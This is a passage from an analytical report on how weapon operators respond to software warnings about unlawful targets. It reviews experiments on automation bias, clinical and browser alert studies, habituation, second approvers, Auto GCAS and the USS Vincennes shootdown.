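There are good reasons to expect a lower rate from real operators. The participants had only a memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second, and the symbol that would have given them the answer was gone. Taking a second opinion in that position is sensible if the adviser is reliable, but they wrongly assumed that it was. An operator looking at headstones on a live video feed has much better evidence. The participants were also students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues admit that the task wasn't particularly stressful and didn't resemble real military procedures. In most versions of the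 experiment, the robot repeated its opinion just before the firing decision, so those figures reflect two rounds of persuasion.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

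Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

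The paper reports several rates that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed, out of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Answers changed, in the paper's comparison of different kinds of advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, out of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (estimated by a statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
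| Correct AI advice "rejected", out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows appear to measure the same thing, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why the figures in the second are about half those in the first. The fourth row is the most useful guide to commission errors, because it covers only the rounds in which people received wrong advice. Cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in 12, and the public more than one time in six.

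The last row needs more caution because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer when they received correct advice, and so had nothing to change. If about half the advice was correct, the published totals imply that cadets kept their first answer in nearly 90% of the rounds with correct advice, which is much easier to explain if most of them already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues treat the row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. If my inference from the totals is right, the 44% is very weak evidence of how often an operator would dismiss a true warning.

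The gap between these results and those of Holbrook and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Their robot agreed with people half the time, and almost nobody changed their answer when it did. Across all rounds, people therefore changed about 30% of their identifications in the first robot experiment and 35% in the second, compared with 14% for cadets and 23% for the public here. Some of the remaining difference may be because people in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice by comparing the picture with a guide to the three features.

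#### Whether training explains the difference

The cadets' training may explain their better results. West Point teaches all its cadets something about AI, and they were more sceptical of it than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. Cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation.

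The groups differed in ways besides training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. Women made up 57% of the public sample but only 28% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Most importantly, nobody assigned people to West Point at random, so the academy may attract or select people who trust their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training made the difference.

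A small amount of training might even make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the full public survey of 9,000 adults, which found that automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and less common among those who knew a lot. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether a short briefing on the warning software helps before relying on one.

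### Labels that made no measurable difference

Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues got a very different result with a more realistic task in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They asked 81 officer cadets to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

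In one set of clips, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera and approached a friendly soldier. In the other set, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. The rest had labels that imitated object-recognition software, which draws a box around an object and names it. These labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others.

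Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision.

The cadets did have mistakes to correct. They did much worse in the cabin clips when the stranger held a camera. A rough calculation from the published model suggests that, in the sharper versions, they made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Dobos and colleagues don't report these percentages, and the calculation assumes that their model is the usual kind for yes-or-no decisions. If it is roughly right, correct labels could have prevented many unlawful shots.

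The researchers offer two explanations. They had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, so some may have disregarded them completely. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves, even when they accept that a machine is probably accurate.

A third possibility is that the labels didn't give the cadets enough reason to stop. A cadet who read "camera" still had to work out that the person holding it might be harmless. A runtime warning would state that conclusion and name the rule. It would also interrupt the shot, whereas the cadets could fire without reading a label. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against passive labels than against a two-trigger warning.

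The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error included an increase in correct decisions from 50% to about 60%, which would matter to a weapon designer.

### Advice about civilian lives

People might resist a machine's warning about a cemetery more strongly than a purely factual claim, such as that someone is holding a camera, because the warning also carries a judgement about what the operator should do.

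In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied such advice with 62 American military cadets. Each cadet worked on command exercises for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from all the soldiers and no civilians dying (6 million deaths) to all the civilians and no soldiers dying (4 million deaths).

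After the cadets made a first choice, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets, 30 of the 62, changed their answer. The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than they had been at first, and only one was less so.

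The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. After the first recommendation, 49% of cadets changed their answer for the robot and 48% for the human. This is surprising because some cadets said they distrusted the robot, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Evidently, people can say this and still be swayed by a machine's recommendations.

The second recommendation is encouraging for runtime warnings, since every cadet who changed their choice after it moved towards sparing civilians. But all the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, so many may have simply returned to their original view once the assistant stopped recommending against it. They also had no target in front of them and no fighters about to escape. The first recommendation is more worrying, because it persuaded many cadets to accept more civilian deaths than they had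 initially chosen.

### Telling people how reliable the machine is

Warning operators that the software makes mistakes is an obvious precaution, but without an error rate, people can use the warning to justify either following the machine or ignoring it. Participants in both the robot experiments and the Australian experiment knew that the software made mistakes. Those in the robot experiments usually followed the machine anyway, while those in the Australian experiment seem to have ignored it.

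In the aircraft task, cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing and training. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated to the adviser's reliability.

But in this experiment, the researchers chose whether the advice was correct independently of how they described the adviser, so the cadets gained nothing by responding sensibly to the description. If a manufacturer exaggerated how well it had tested its warning software, operators trained to pay attention to such claims might be easier to mislead than people who ignored them.

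Soldiers have faced a similar problem with devices meant to stop them from shooting their own side. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes two designs in which a soldier sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target. If a signal comes back, the target is a friend. The laboratory study tested aids that were correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, in order to examine overreliance and underreliance together.

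*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) reports a live-fire test in which twelve military police officers used rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they shot at, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed. The aid caused no practical increase in reaction time, which is weak evidence that checking with a machine need not slow a shooter down. However, the sample was very small, and reading a warning about the law would take longer than noticing the aid's signal.

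Even a soldier who knows how reliable an identification device is can misjudge the risk of shooting at a target that doesn't reply, because that risk also depends on the mix of friends and enemies. Suppose the device gets a reply from 90% of friends and never from an enemy. If a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, five friends and all 50 enemies don't reply, so 9% of the silent targets are friends. If the soldier meets 90 friends and 10 enemies instead, nine friends and all 10 enemies don't reply, so 47% of the silent targets are friends.

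It would therefore be more useful to tell the soldier how many silent targets in this area are likely to be friends. For a legal warning, the operator similarly needs to know how often an unlawful shot produces no warning. That rate is hard to estimate, since nobody gets an alert when the software misses an unlawful shot.

Civilians add another problem for the friend-or-foe device. They don't carry the equipment that replies to it, so it would get no reply from either a farmer or an enemy fighter.

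### When no warning appears

The absence of a runtime warning matters just as much as a warning, and operators would encounter it far more often. In the example from the previous section, the software gives no warning on 933 of 1,000 intended shots.

Relying on the absence of a warning leads to omission errors. Dobos and colleagues attribute these to too much dependence on automated cues, citing a 1999 paper by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The term fits a weapon slightly awkwardly, because an operator who gets no warning still acts, firing the weapon with the first pull of the trigger. The operator omits the check they would have made without the software, such as asking whether the building is a school.

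How much reassurance silence should give depends on whether the software could have detected the problem. Suppose an operator watching the video thinks there is a 30% chance that a building is a school. The software flags 90% of the schools on its map, and also wrongly flags 5% of other buildings. It flags schools that are missing from the map at the same 5% rate. The operator tries to fire and no warning would appear:

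| Share of real schools that are on the map | Chance that the building is a school, given no warning |
|---|---|
| All | 4% |
| Half | 19% |
| None | 30% |

The absence of a warning is strong evidence that a building isn't a school if the system's map is complete, but it shouldn't reassure the operator at all if the map leaves out every school. By the time the operator knows that no warning came, the weapon has fired and it is too late to reconsider. The danger is that operators who expect a warning will take a shot they would otherwise have checked.

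The robot experiments hint at how the lack of a warning might affect people. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100 on average, although its agreement was random. An operator who treats the lack of a warning as the machine's agreement could become more confident in the same way. But the robot always stated its opinion, so the experiments didn't test the effect of silence.

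People may also assume that a stranger is hostile when they lack information. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 464 American adults in 2016 about a pilot who could bomb a farmhouse in Iraq. A member of the extremist group ISIS who made chemical weapons was inside with one other person. When the second person was an innocent civilian farmer, 24% said the pilot should fire. When the second person was another ISIS soldier, 78% did, and when nothing was known about the second person, 58% did. Respondents also rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than any of the other bystanders who weren't soldiers, including one who profited from the war.

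The study involved no machine, and its respondents were members of the public reading a story. Still, it suggests that a message identifying somebody as a civilian might prevent a shot that an operator would take at an unidentified person. It also suggests a problem with the "unknown" messages that could tell operators when the software had no recent map. Designers would intend "Occupants: unknown" as a reason for caution, but if operators think like these respondents, many would read it as permission. A message such as "Occupants: not checked, may include civilians" might work better, but it would need testing.

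Omission errors could become more common as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Over time, operators may also lose the ability to check the machine's advice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this "moral deskilling", and Dobos and colleagues describe the concern that people who hand over ethical decisions to a machine will get worse at making them. This remains a hypothesis for weapon operators. The cadets who used an assistant for three months had it for longer than anyone else in these experiments, but the researchers didn't measure whether the cadets' own judgement had declined. If weapon operators' judgement did decline, they might attempt enough extra unlawful shots to cancel the benefit of the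 warnings.

None of the shooting and identification experiments with machine advice described here measured omission errors. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer. In the Australian task, a missing label didn't mean that the software had found nothing wrong. A better experiment would let operators get used to software that nearly always warned them about protected sites, then show them a school that it had missed. The researchers would compare how often these operators fired at the school with how often operators who had never used the software did. Any extra shots by the first group would be errors caused by relying on the software to warn them.

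### Ignoring true warnings and obeying false ones

Operators could plausibly obey a false warning or dismiss a correct message. Kahn and colleagues believe the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes dismissed a correct message before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The experiments suggest that which mistake people make depends a lot on the quality of their own evidence. People relying on a fading memory tended to follow the robot, while people watching a video tended to trust their eyes. This is often reasonable, but the Australian cadets apparently trusted their eyes while shooting people who were holding cameras. People can see a target and still misinterpret it, so feeling sure is a poor reason to ignore a warning.

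It is harder to predict what operators would do with a warning they can't check, such as one that a plain concrete building is a school. The robot experiments suggest they would usually obey it, but the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest they would ignore it if most such warnings were false. The most likely reason for the difference is that the students in the chemical plant experiments had many alarms and could learn how often their system was right, while the people working with the robot had 12 rounds and never found out whether they or the robot had been correct.

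Weapon operators fall between the two, because they would learn mostly from the warnings they can check. After enough false warnings about mourners on a road, they might also stop believing warnings about schools, even if the school warnings come from a different database and are much more accurate.

A high heed rate therefore doesn't prove that a warning works. Suppose two groups of operators each see the 18 true and 49 false warnings from the earlier example, and each holds fire after 60% of them. The first group can't tell true warnings from false ones, so it stops about 11 unlawful shots and 29 lawful ones, as before. The second heeds 90% of the true warnings and 49% of the false ones, so it stops about 16 unlawful shots and 24 lawful ones. Both groups would have the same override rate in a log. To tell them apart, a military would have to mix true and false warnings into training exercises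 where the instructors know which warnings are true.

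## What a required second action adds

In the two-trigger design, the operator sees a warning and has to pull the trigger again to fire. The warning alone might persuade the operator to hold fire, so the second pull needs its own justification. The second pull could catch a slip, such as a finger pressing too hard, make the operator pause and look at the scene again, or make the operator think about the rule. But it could also become a habit, so that the operator pulls twice without pausing or thinking.

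To separate the effect of the second action from the effect of the warning, an experiment has to show everyone a similar warning but require only some people to respond to it. A hospital trial came close to this design.

### A trial of alerts that demand a response

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One was a standard commercial alert that needed no response, and the other was a customised alert that required one.

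Clinicians dropped the drug after 28% of the standard alerts and 25% of the alerts that required a response, a difference that chance could easily explain. By a rough conversion of the published figures, the true rate for the alert that required a response could be anywhere from about 15% to 35%, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or a fairly serious harm. The customised alert may also have differed from the commercial one in wording or layout, which could have masked an effect.

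Like an operator facing a second trigger pull, the clinicians had already decided what to do and needed only one more action to do it. But hospital staff see alerts all day and may have been dismissing them automatically before the trial began. An operator who sees two warnings a year might take the second pull more seriously.

### Slips

Requiring two actions is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but the two-trigger design requires a second pull only when the software has flagged the shot. If an operator's finger slips while the weapon is aimed at a target that violates no constraint, the weapon fires on the first pull. Designers could require a second pull for every shot, but operators would probably learn the two pulls as a single movement, as computer users do with a double click.

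A warning could even cause a slip if the required second action is another trigger pull. An operator who pulls the trigger and sees nothing happen may pull it again, as people do with a lift button, before reading why the weapon didn't fire. A separate switch for the second action would be safer, because a reflexive second pull would then do nothing.

### How long people pause

Web browsers provide far more data than hospitals on warnings that people can dismiss. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed users. Some warned of sites that could infect the computer with malware or trick people into giving away information such as passwords (phishing). Others appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity.

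| Warning | Browser | Clicks needed to continue | Warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 1 | 7.2% |
| Malware | Chrome | 2 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Firefox | 1 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 2 | 18.0% |
| Site identity | Firefox | 3 | 33.0% |
| Site identity | Chrome | 1 | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. Many of the identity warnings were probably false alarms, because a badly configured but harmless website can trigger one.

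Chrome users continued past malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Chrome's designers had added the second click because they expected it to be a strong deterrent.

The identity warnings seem to show the opposite, since far fewer people continued in Firefox, where it took three clicks, than in Chrome. But Akhawe and Felt doubt that the clicks were the reason, because about 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last step completed it. Firefox also remembered the user's decision by default, so repeat visits to the same site didn't add to the count each time. And Chrome blocked some important sites, which kept warnings that people might have heeded out of its figures. The blocking alone could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

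They explain the weak effect of extra clicks by suggesting that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that more clicks seldom change the decision. They add that clicks might start to deter people once the process is difficult enough. They didn't design the study to test this.

Still, about 15% of people turned back at Firefox's last step. In the running example, operators hold fire after 60% of warnings and still fire about 7 unlawful and 20 lawful shots after the rest. If they turned back 15% of the time at the second pull, that would prevent about one more unlawful shot and three more lawful ones. Even this estimate may be too high, because Firefox's last step also gave details about the problem that the first page didn't show.

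Of the Chrome users who clicked through an identity warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Of those who left the site instead, 47% did so within 3.5 seconds. Requiring a second trigger pull, with no minimum delay, might give the operator only a second or two, which is enough time to read "target in cemetery" but not to check the image for headstones.

Users also rarely looked for more information, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of its identity warnings. Chrome named the specific problem in the main message, and click-through rates ranged from 57% to 82% depending on the problem. Firefox showed this detail only in the last step, where it made little difference. A weapon's warning should therefore state the rule and the evidence immediately. The detailed legal text in Arkin and colleagues' two-key override might help a reviewer afterwards, but few operators would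 open it before firing.

Expertise may not make people more likely to heed a warning. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt treat as more technically skilled on average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and the researchers did not measure skill directly. Skilled users may click through more often because they are more confident in their own judgement, and weapon operators might be similarly confident.

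The browser data come from people making real decisions, which matters because laboratory studies can exaggerate how often people dismiss warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Operators in a simulator may dismiss warnings they would take seriously if real people were on the screen.

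### How a second action becomes a habit

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating. Unlike alarm fatigue, it can happen even when every warning is true and important. It also starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer warning, and fell further after that.

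People might recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still obey it, so less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested this with 102 students who installed and ranked phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a message listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students were told to reject any app that could do any of four things, such as delete their photos or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on this rule and could lose course credit for breaking it too often.

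At first, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose messages always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those who saw 16 versions of the message, half of them animated, still rejected 76%.

The students suffered no harm from installing the forbidden apps, so some may have concluded that the rule didn't matter. But this was equally true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

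Students saw about five messages a day, or roughly 70 over the three weeks, and about a third of these concerned forbidden apps. Their responses also partly recovered after a day without messages. A weapon operator who saw two warnings a year would need 35 years to see 70, but training could supply the repetition. Somebody who has pulled the trigger twice in each of hundreds of simulated attacks could do it automatically in a real one.

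People habituated to a message may also fail to notice when it changes. In an experiment cited by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. An operator who has dismissed several warnings about headstones could miss that the latest one is about mourners.

Designers can easily vary a warning's appearance, but only within limits on a weapon. In one of the earlier experiments that Vance and colleagues review, people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position. Moving buttons is fine on a computer but dangerous on a weapon, where operators need to find the controls without looking. American safety guidance calls for standardised controls on unmanned systems. Designers could still vary the message while leaving the trigger where it is.

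### Making the operator think

A different approach is to require an action that people can't easily complete without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested such methods, called cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One example is having people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance on the machine's advice compared with simply explaining the advice.

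In the two-trigger design, the operator already commits to the shot with the first pull before seeing the objection. People also answered first in the robot experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, but they still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed, so committing first evidently doesn't protect people whose own evidence is poor.

Reducing overreliance is also not enough. Operators should resist false warnings but follow true ones, and an operator who has already committed to a shot may be inclined to defend it. A forcing function would be worthwhile if it helped operators tell true warnings from false ones, but it could increase unlawful shots if it only made them more stubborn.

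*To Trust or to Think* also reports a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A military that asked operators which interface they preferred might therefore choose one they perform worse with. The forcing functions helped people with a high "need for cognition", those who enjoy effortful thinking, much more than others.

For a weapon, the second action could be answering a question about the scene. An operator warned about the cemetery might have to choose between "no mourners present", "this is not a cemetery" and "commander has approved this attack", instead of pulling the trigger again. Each answer would be a specific claim that somebody could check later. Operators might still learn to press whichever option worked last time, so the idea would need testing with repeated warnings.

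### Blocking the action

A second trigger pull is a soft stop, which the user can dismiss alone, whereas a hard stop needs a separate release. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a nearly hard stop with 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking both.

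If a patient was already on one of the drugs, the software blocked an order for the other. The clinician could get past the block by phoning the pharmacist, or by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians in the control group saw no block, but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, which was the hospital's usual practice.

Clinicians abandoned the order after 57% of the 194 blocks. In the control group, clinicians abandoned 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered a block.

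The control group had a phone call rather than a dismissible on-screen alert, so this trial alone can't show how much of the effect came from the block itself. In the painkiller trial, which offers a rough comparison, clinicians dropped the drug after 25% to 28% of dismissible alerts, about half the rate for the block. The two trials concerned different drugs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a block works considerably better than an alert clinicians can dismiss.

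Clinicians responded best to the block in the first three months. Their response then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Even a hard stop may become less effective once people know how to bypass it.

The block also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The hospital's ethics review board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the block to the control group. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the delays harmed none of the four patients.

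If clinicians had dropped only 13.5% of the blocked orders, as in the control group, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 more orders, with one serious delay for every 21 or so. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many patients would have bled without it. Strom and Schinnar write that they can't tell without further reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

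The delays should concern weapon designers because they happened even though the rule was medically sound and clinicians could phone the pharmacist to release the block. Four patients still went without a drug they needed. Perhaps some clinicians didn't realise that the order had failed, or took the message as final. A designer who adds a two-key override to a weapon can't assume that operators will use it whenever the software is wrong. Soldiers waiting for covering fire could also come to harm within minutes.

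### When the machine acts by itself

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, does more than warn fighter pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, it first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and hands control back.

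Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in an F-16. With the aircraft seconds from the ground, his instructor repeatedly radioed for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive. A louder or better-worded warning could not have done this because the student was unconscious.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher figures when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports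 that the US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers.

These figures count rescues by the automatic manoeuvre but not crashes that pilots avoided by responding to a warning, so they can't show how much better automatic action is than a warning alone. They show that warnings don't save some people who badly want to heed them. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

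Automatic ground avoidance in aircraft does not justify making a weapon hold fire whenever its software detects a violation. Avoiding the ground is almost always right, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Holding fire can be wrong, and somebody may die as a result. The evidence is also much better for the aircraft, because mountains stay where the map shows them, while mourners move and buildings become schools.

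Blocking a weapon from firing also requires much more confidence that the software is right than an automatic climb does, because the block overrules an operator who is conscious and intends to fire. The automatic climb does what the pilot would do if able, since the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground.

One part of the aircraft's design does carry over to a legal block on a weapon, which would need similar restraint. The aircraft's developers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The system has to let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, and it acts only at the last moment. Some crashes may be impossible to prevent under those conditions, but a system that kept interrupting low-level missions would give pilots a reason to switch it off.

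### Whether a second person really checks

Arkin and colleagues' two-key override adds a superior who must also approve the shot. This should help if the superior examines the case independently. In the running example, a lone operator who heeds 60% of warnings stops about 11 unlawful and 29 lawful shots. The rest go to the superior, who might respond in several ways:

| What the superior does | Unlawful shots stopped | Lawful shots stopped |
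|---|---|---|
| Approves every request | 11 | 29 |
| Refuses 60% of requests, without telling lawful shots from unlawful ones | 15 | 41 |
| Refuses 80% of the unlawful shots and 20% of the lawful ones | 17 | 33 |

A superior who always defers adds only delay. One who refuses at random prevents four more unlawful shots but also stops 12 more lawful ones. The benefit comes from a superior who can tell unlawful shots from lawful ones, perhaps from a newer map or a call to a unit near the cemetery.

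The figures also assume that the operator is as careful as before. An operator who expects the superior to catch any mistake may approve doubtful shots they would otherwise have rejected. If the superior also assumes that the operator has checked carefully, both will have approved a shot that neither checked.

The hard-stop trial offers indirect evidence on second approvers, because a pharmacist was involved in both groups. In the control group, the pharmacist phoned to advise against the combination, and clinicians mostly kept the order. In the other group, clinicians usually had to phone the pharmacist for permission, and they gave up the order much more often. A second person therefore seems to have more effect when their permission is required than when they only give advice. But clinicians may have dropped some orders just to avoid the call. The trial measured whether clinicians reordered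 the drug, so it can't show whether pharmacists checked each request carefully or approved it without checking.

A superior may well defer somewhat to the operator. In the robot experiments, people became more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. A superior who hears an operator say "the map is wrong, I can see it's a vehicle park" knows the operator's conclusion before looking at the video. Rank may reduce the pressure to agree, since the superior is free to refuse, but it doesn't provide any evidence about the target.

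Designers could make the check more independent by showing the superior the video and the warning, and revealing the operator's opinion only after the superior has recorded a judgement. This applies the commit-first method to the second person, and would take longer than approving a request over the radio. Militaries could also test whether superiors are checking by including bad requests in exercises and counting how many the superiors approve.

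### Choosing the second action

The next table compares the main options. The tap and the block have the best evidence, since both have been tested in a randomised trial in hospitals. The entries for the other options, and most of the entries for how much time each option takes, are informed guesses.

| Second action | Main benefit | Time cost | Likely habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap or second pull | Records that the operator went on after the warning; may stop a few shots | 1 to 2 seconds | High if warnings are frequent or training is repetitive |
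| Typed or selected reason | Makes the operator state a claim that others can check | About 3 to 20 seconds | Fairly high, as operators learn which answer works |
| Enforced delay | Leaves time to look at the scene again | Whatever the designer sets | Moderate; operators may wait without looking |
| Second person | Can bring new information and refuse the shot | From under a minute to many minutes | Moderate; the approver may start agreeing by default |
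| Block with no release | Prevents every flagged shot | The shot itself | Low, but operators may look for another way to fire |

A delay is useful only if the operator can check something during it. Ten extra seconds could help an operator who can search the video for mourners, but not one who has been warned that a plain building is a school. For the school warning, a second person with access to the database would be more useful, if the target will still be there when they answer.

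Designers can also combine these options. A typed reason gives a superior a specific claim to check, and slower actions could be reserved for the most serious warnings. A warning that the target is just outside the mission's boundary might require only a tap, while a warning about a possible school would require another person's approval. Operators would then encounter the slower procedures less often, so they should become habituated to them more slowly.

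## Time pressure, lost links and the record of combat incidents

Another person's approval, or even ten seconds to look again, is useful only if the operator has time for it. Official investigations into several mistaken attacks indicate how long people had, what their equipment had detected and who saw it. Nobody in these incidents had software that checked a shot against legal rules, so any claim about what a runtime warning would have changed is an inference.

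### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. The crew thought the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. Kahn and colleagues believe the crew dismissed a correct message, and some authors say the ship's Aegis combat system had identified an airliner.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis recorded accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, and nobody had advertised it as able to. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and sending a Mode III transponder code, as airliners do. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the code didn't establish that the aircraft was civilian.

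The F-14 label came from an operator who briefly received a Mode II code, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft at the airfield, because the operator had to move his equipment's search area by hand to follow the airliner. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the airliner was descending. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without looking at his own console, which showed a climb. The captain's large screen could not show altitude.

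Two or three minutes before the captain fired, one officer noticed the aircraft climbing, jumped up and called out to him that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the crew went on treating the aircraft as an F-14. Two crew members of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, recalled recognising a commercial flight. They said they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it.

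An ethical governor would probably have given no warning, because the crew had labelled the aircraft an F-14 and no rule forbade shooting at an attacking fighter. To warn them, software would have had to compare the label with the data behind it. It could then have shown something like "Target climbing, inside civilian airway, Dubai flight overdue". All three statements were true, and the crew had the airline timetable.

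The captain might still have fired. Civilian airways covered at least half of the Gulf, and many aircraft would therefore have triggered part of that message. In the previous month, American ships had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

The word "climbing" would have most directly contradicted the crew's report of a rapid descent, but senior officers disagreed about how much it would have mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the question, because the aircraft was low enough to attack whether it was climbing or descending. He still recommended studying a display that showed which of the two an aircraft was doing.

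The ship's recordings also show how people handled on-screen prompts just before firing. The officer coordinating air defence repeatedly got prompts to select a weapon, and he pressed the wrong button five times in little more than a minute before pressing the right one. Another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request an authorisation that this officer hadn't yet given. These prompts concerned procedure, not the law, but a runtime warning would have reached the same people in the same minute. Firing also required several actions, including the captain turning a key, and none of them led anyone to check the altitude.

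### Friendly aircraft and Patriot batteries

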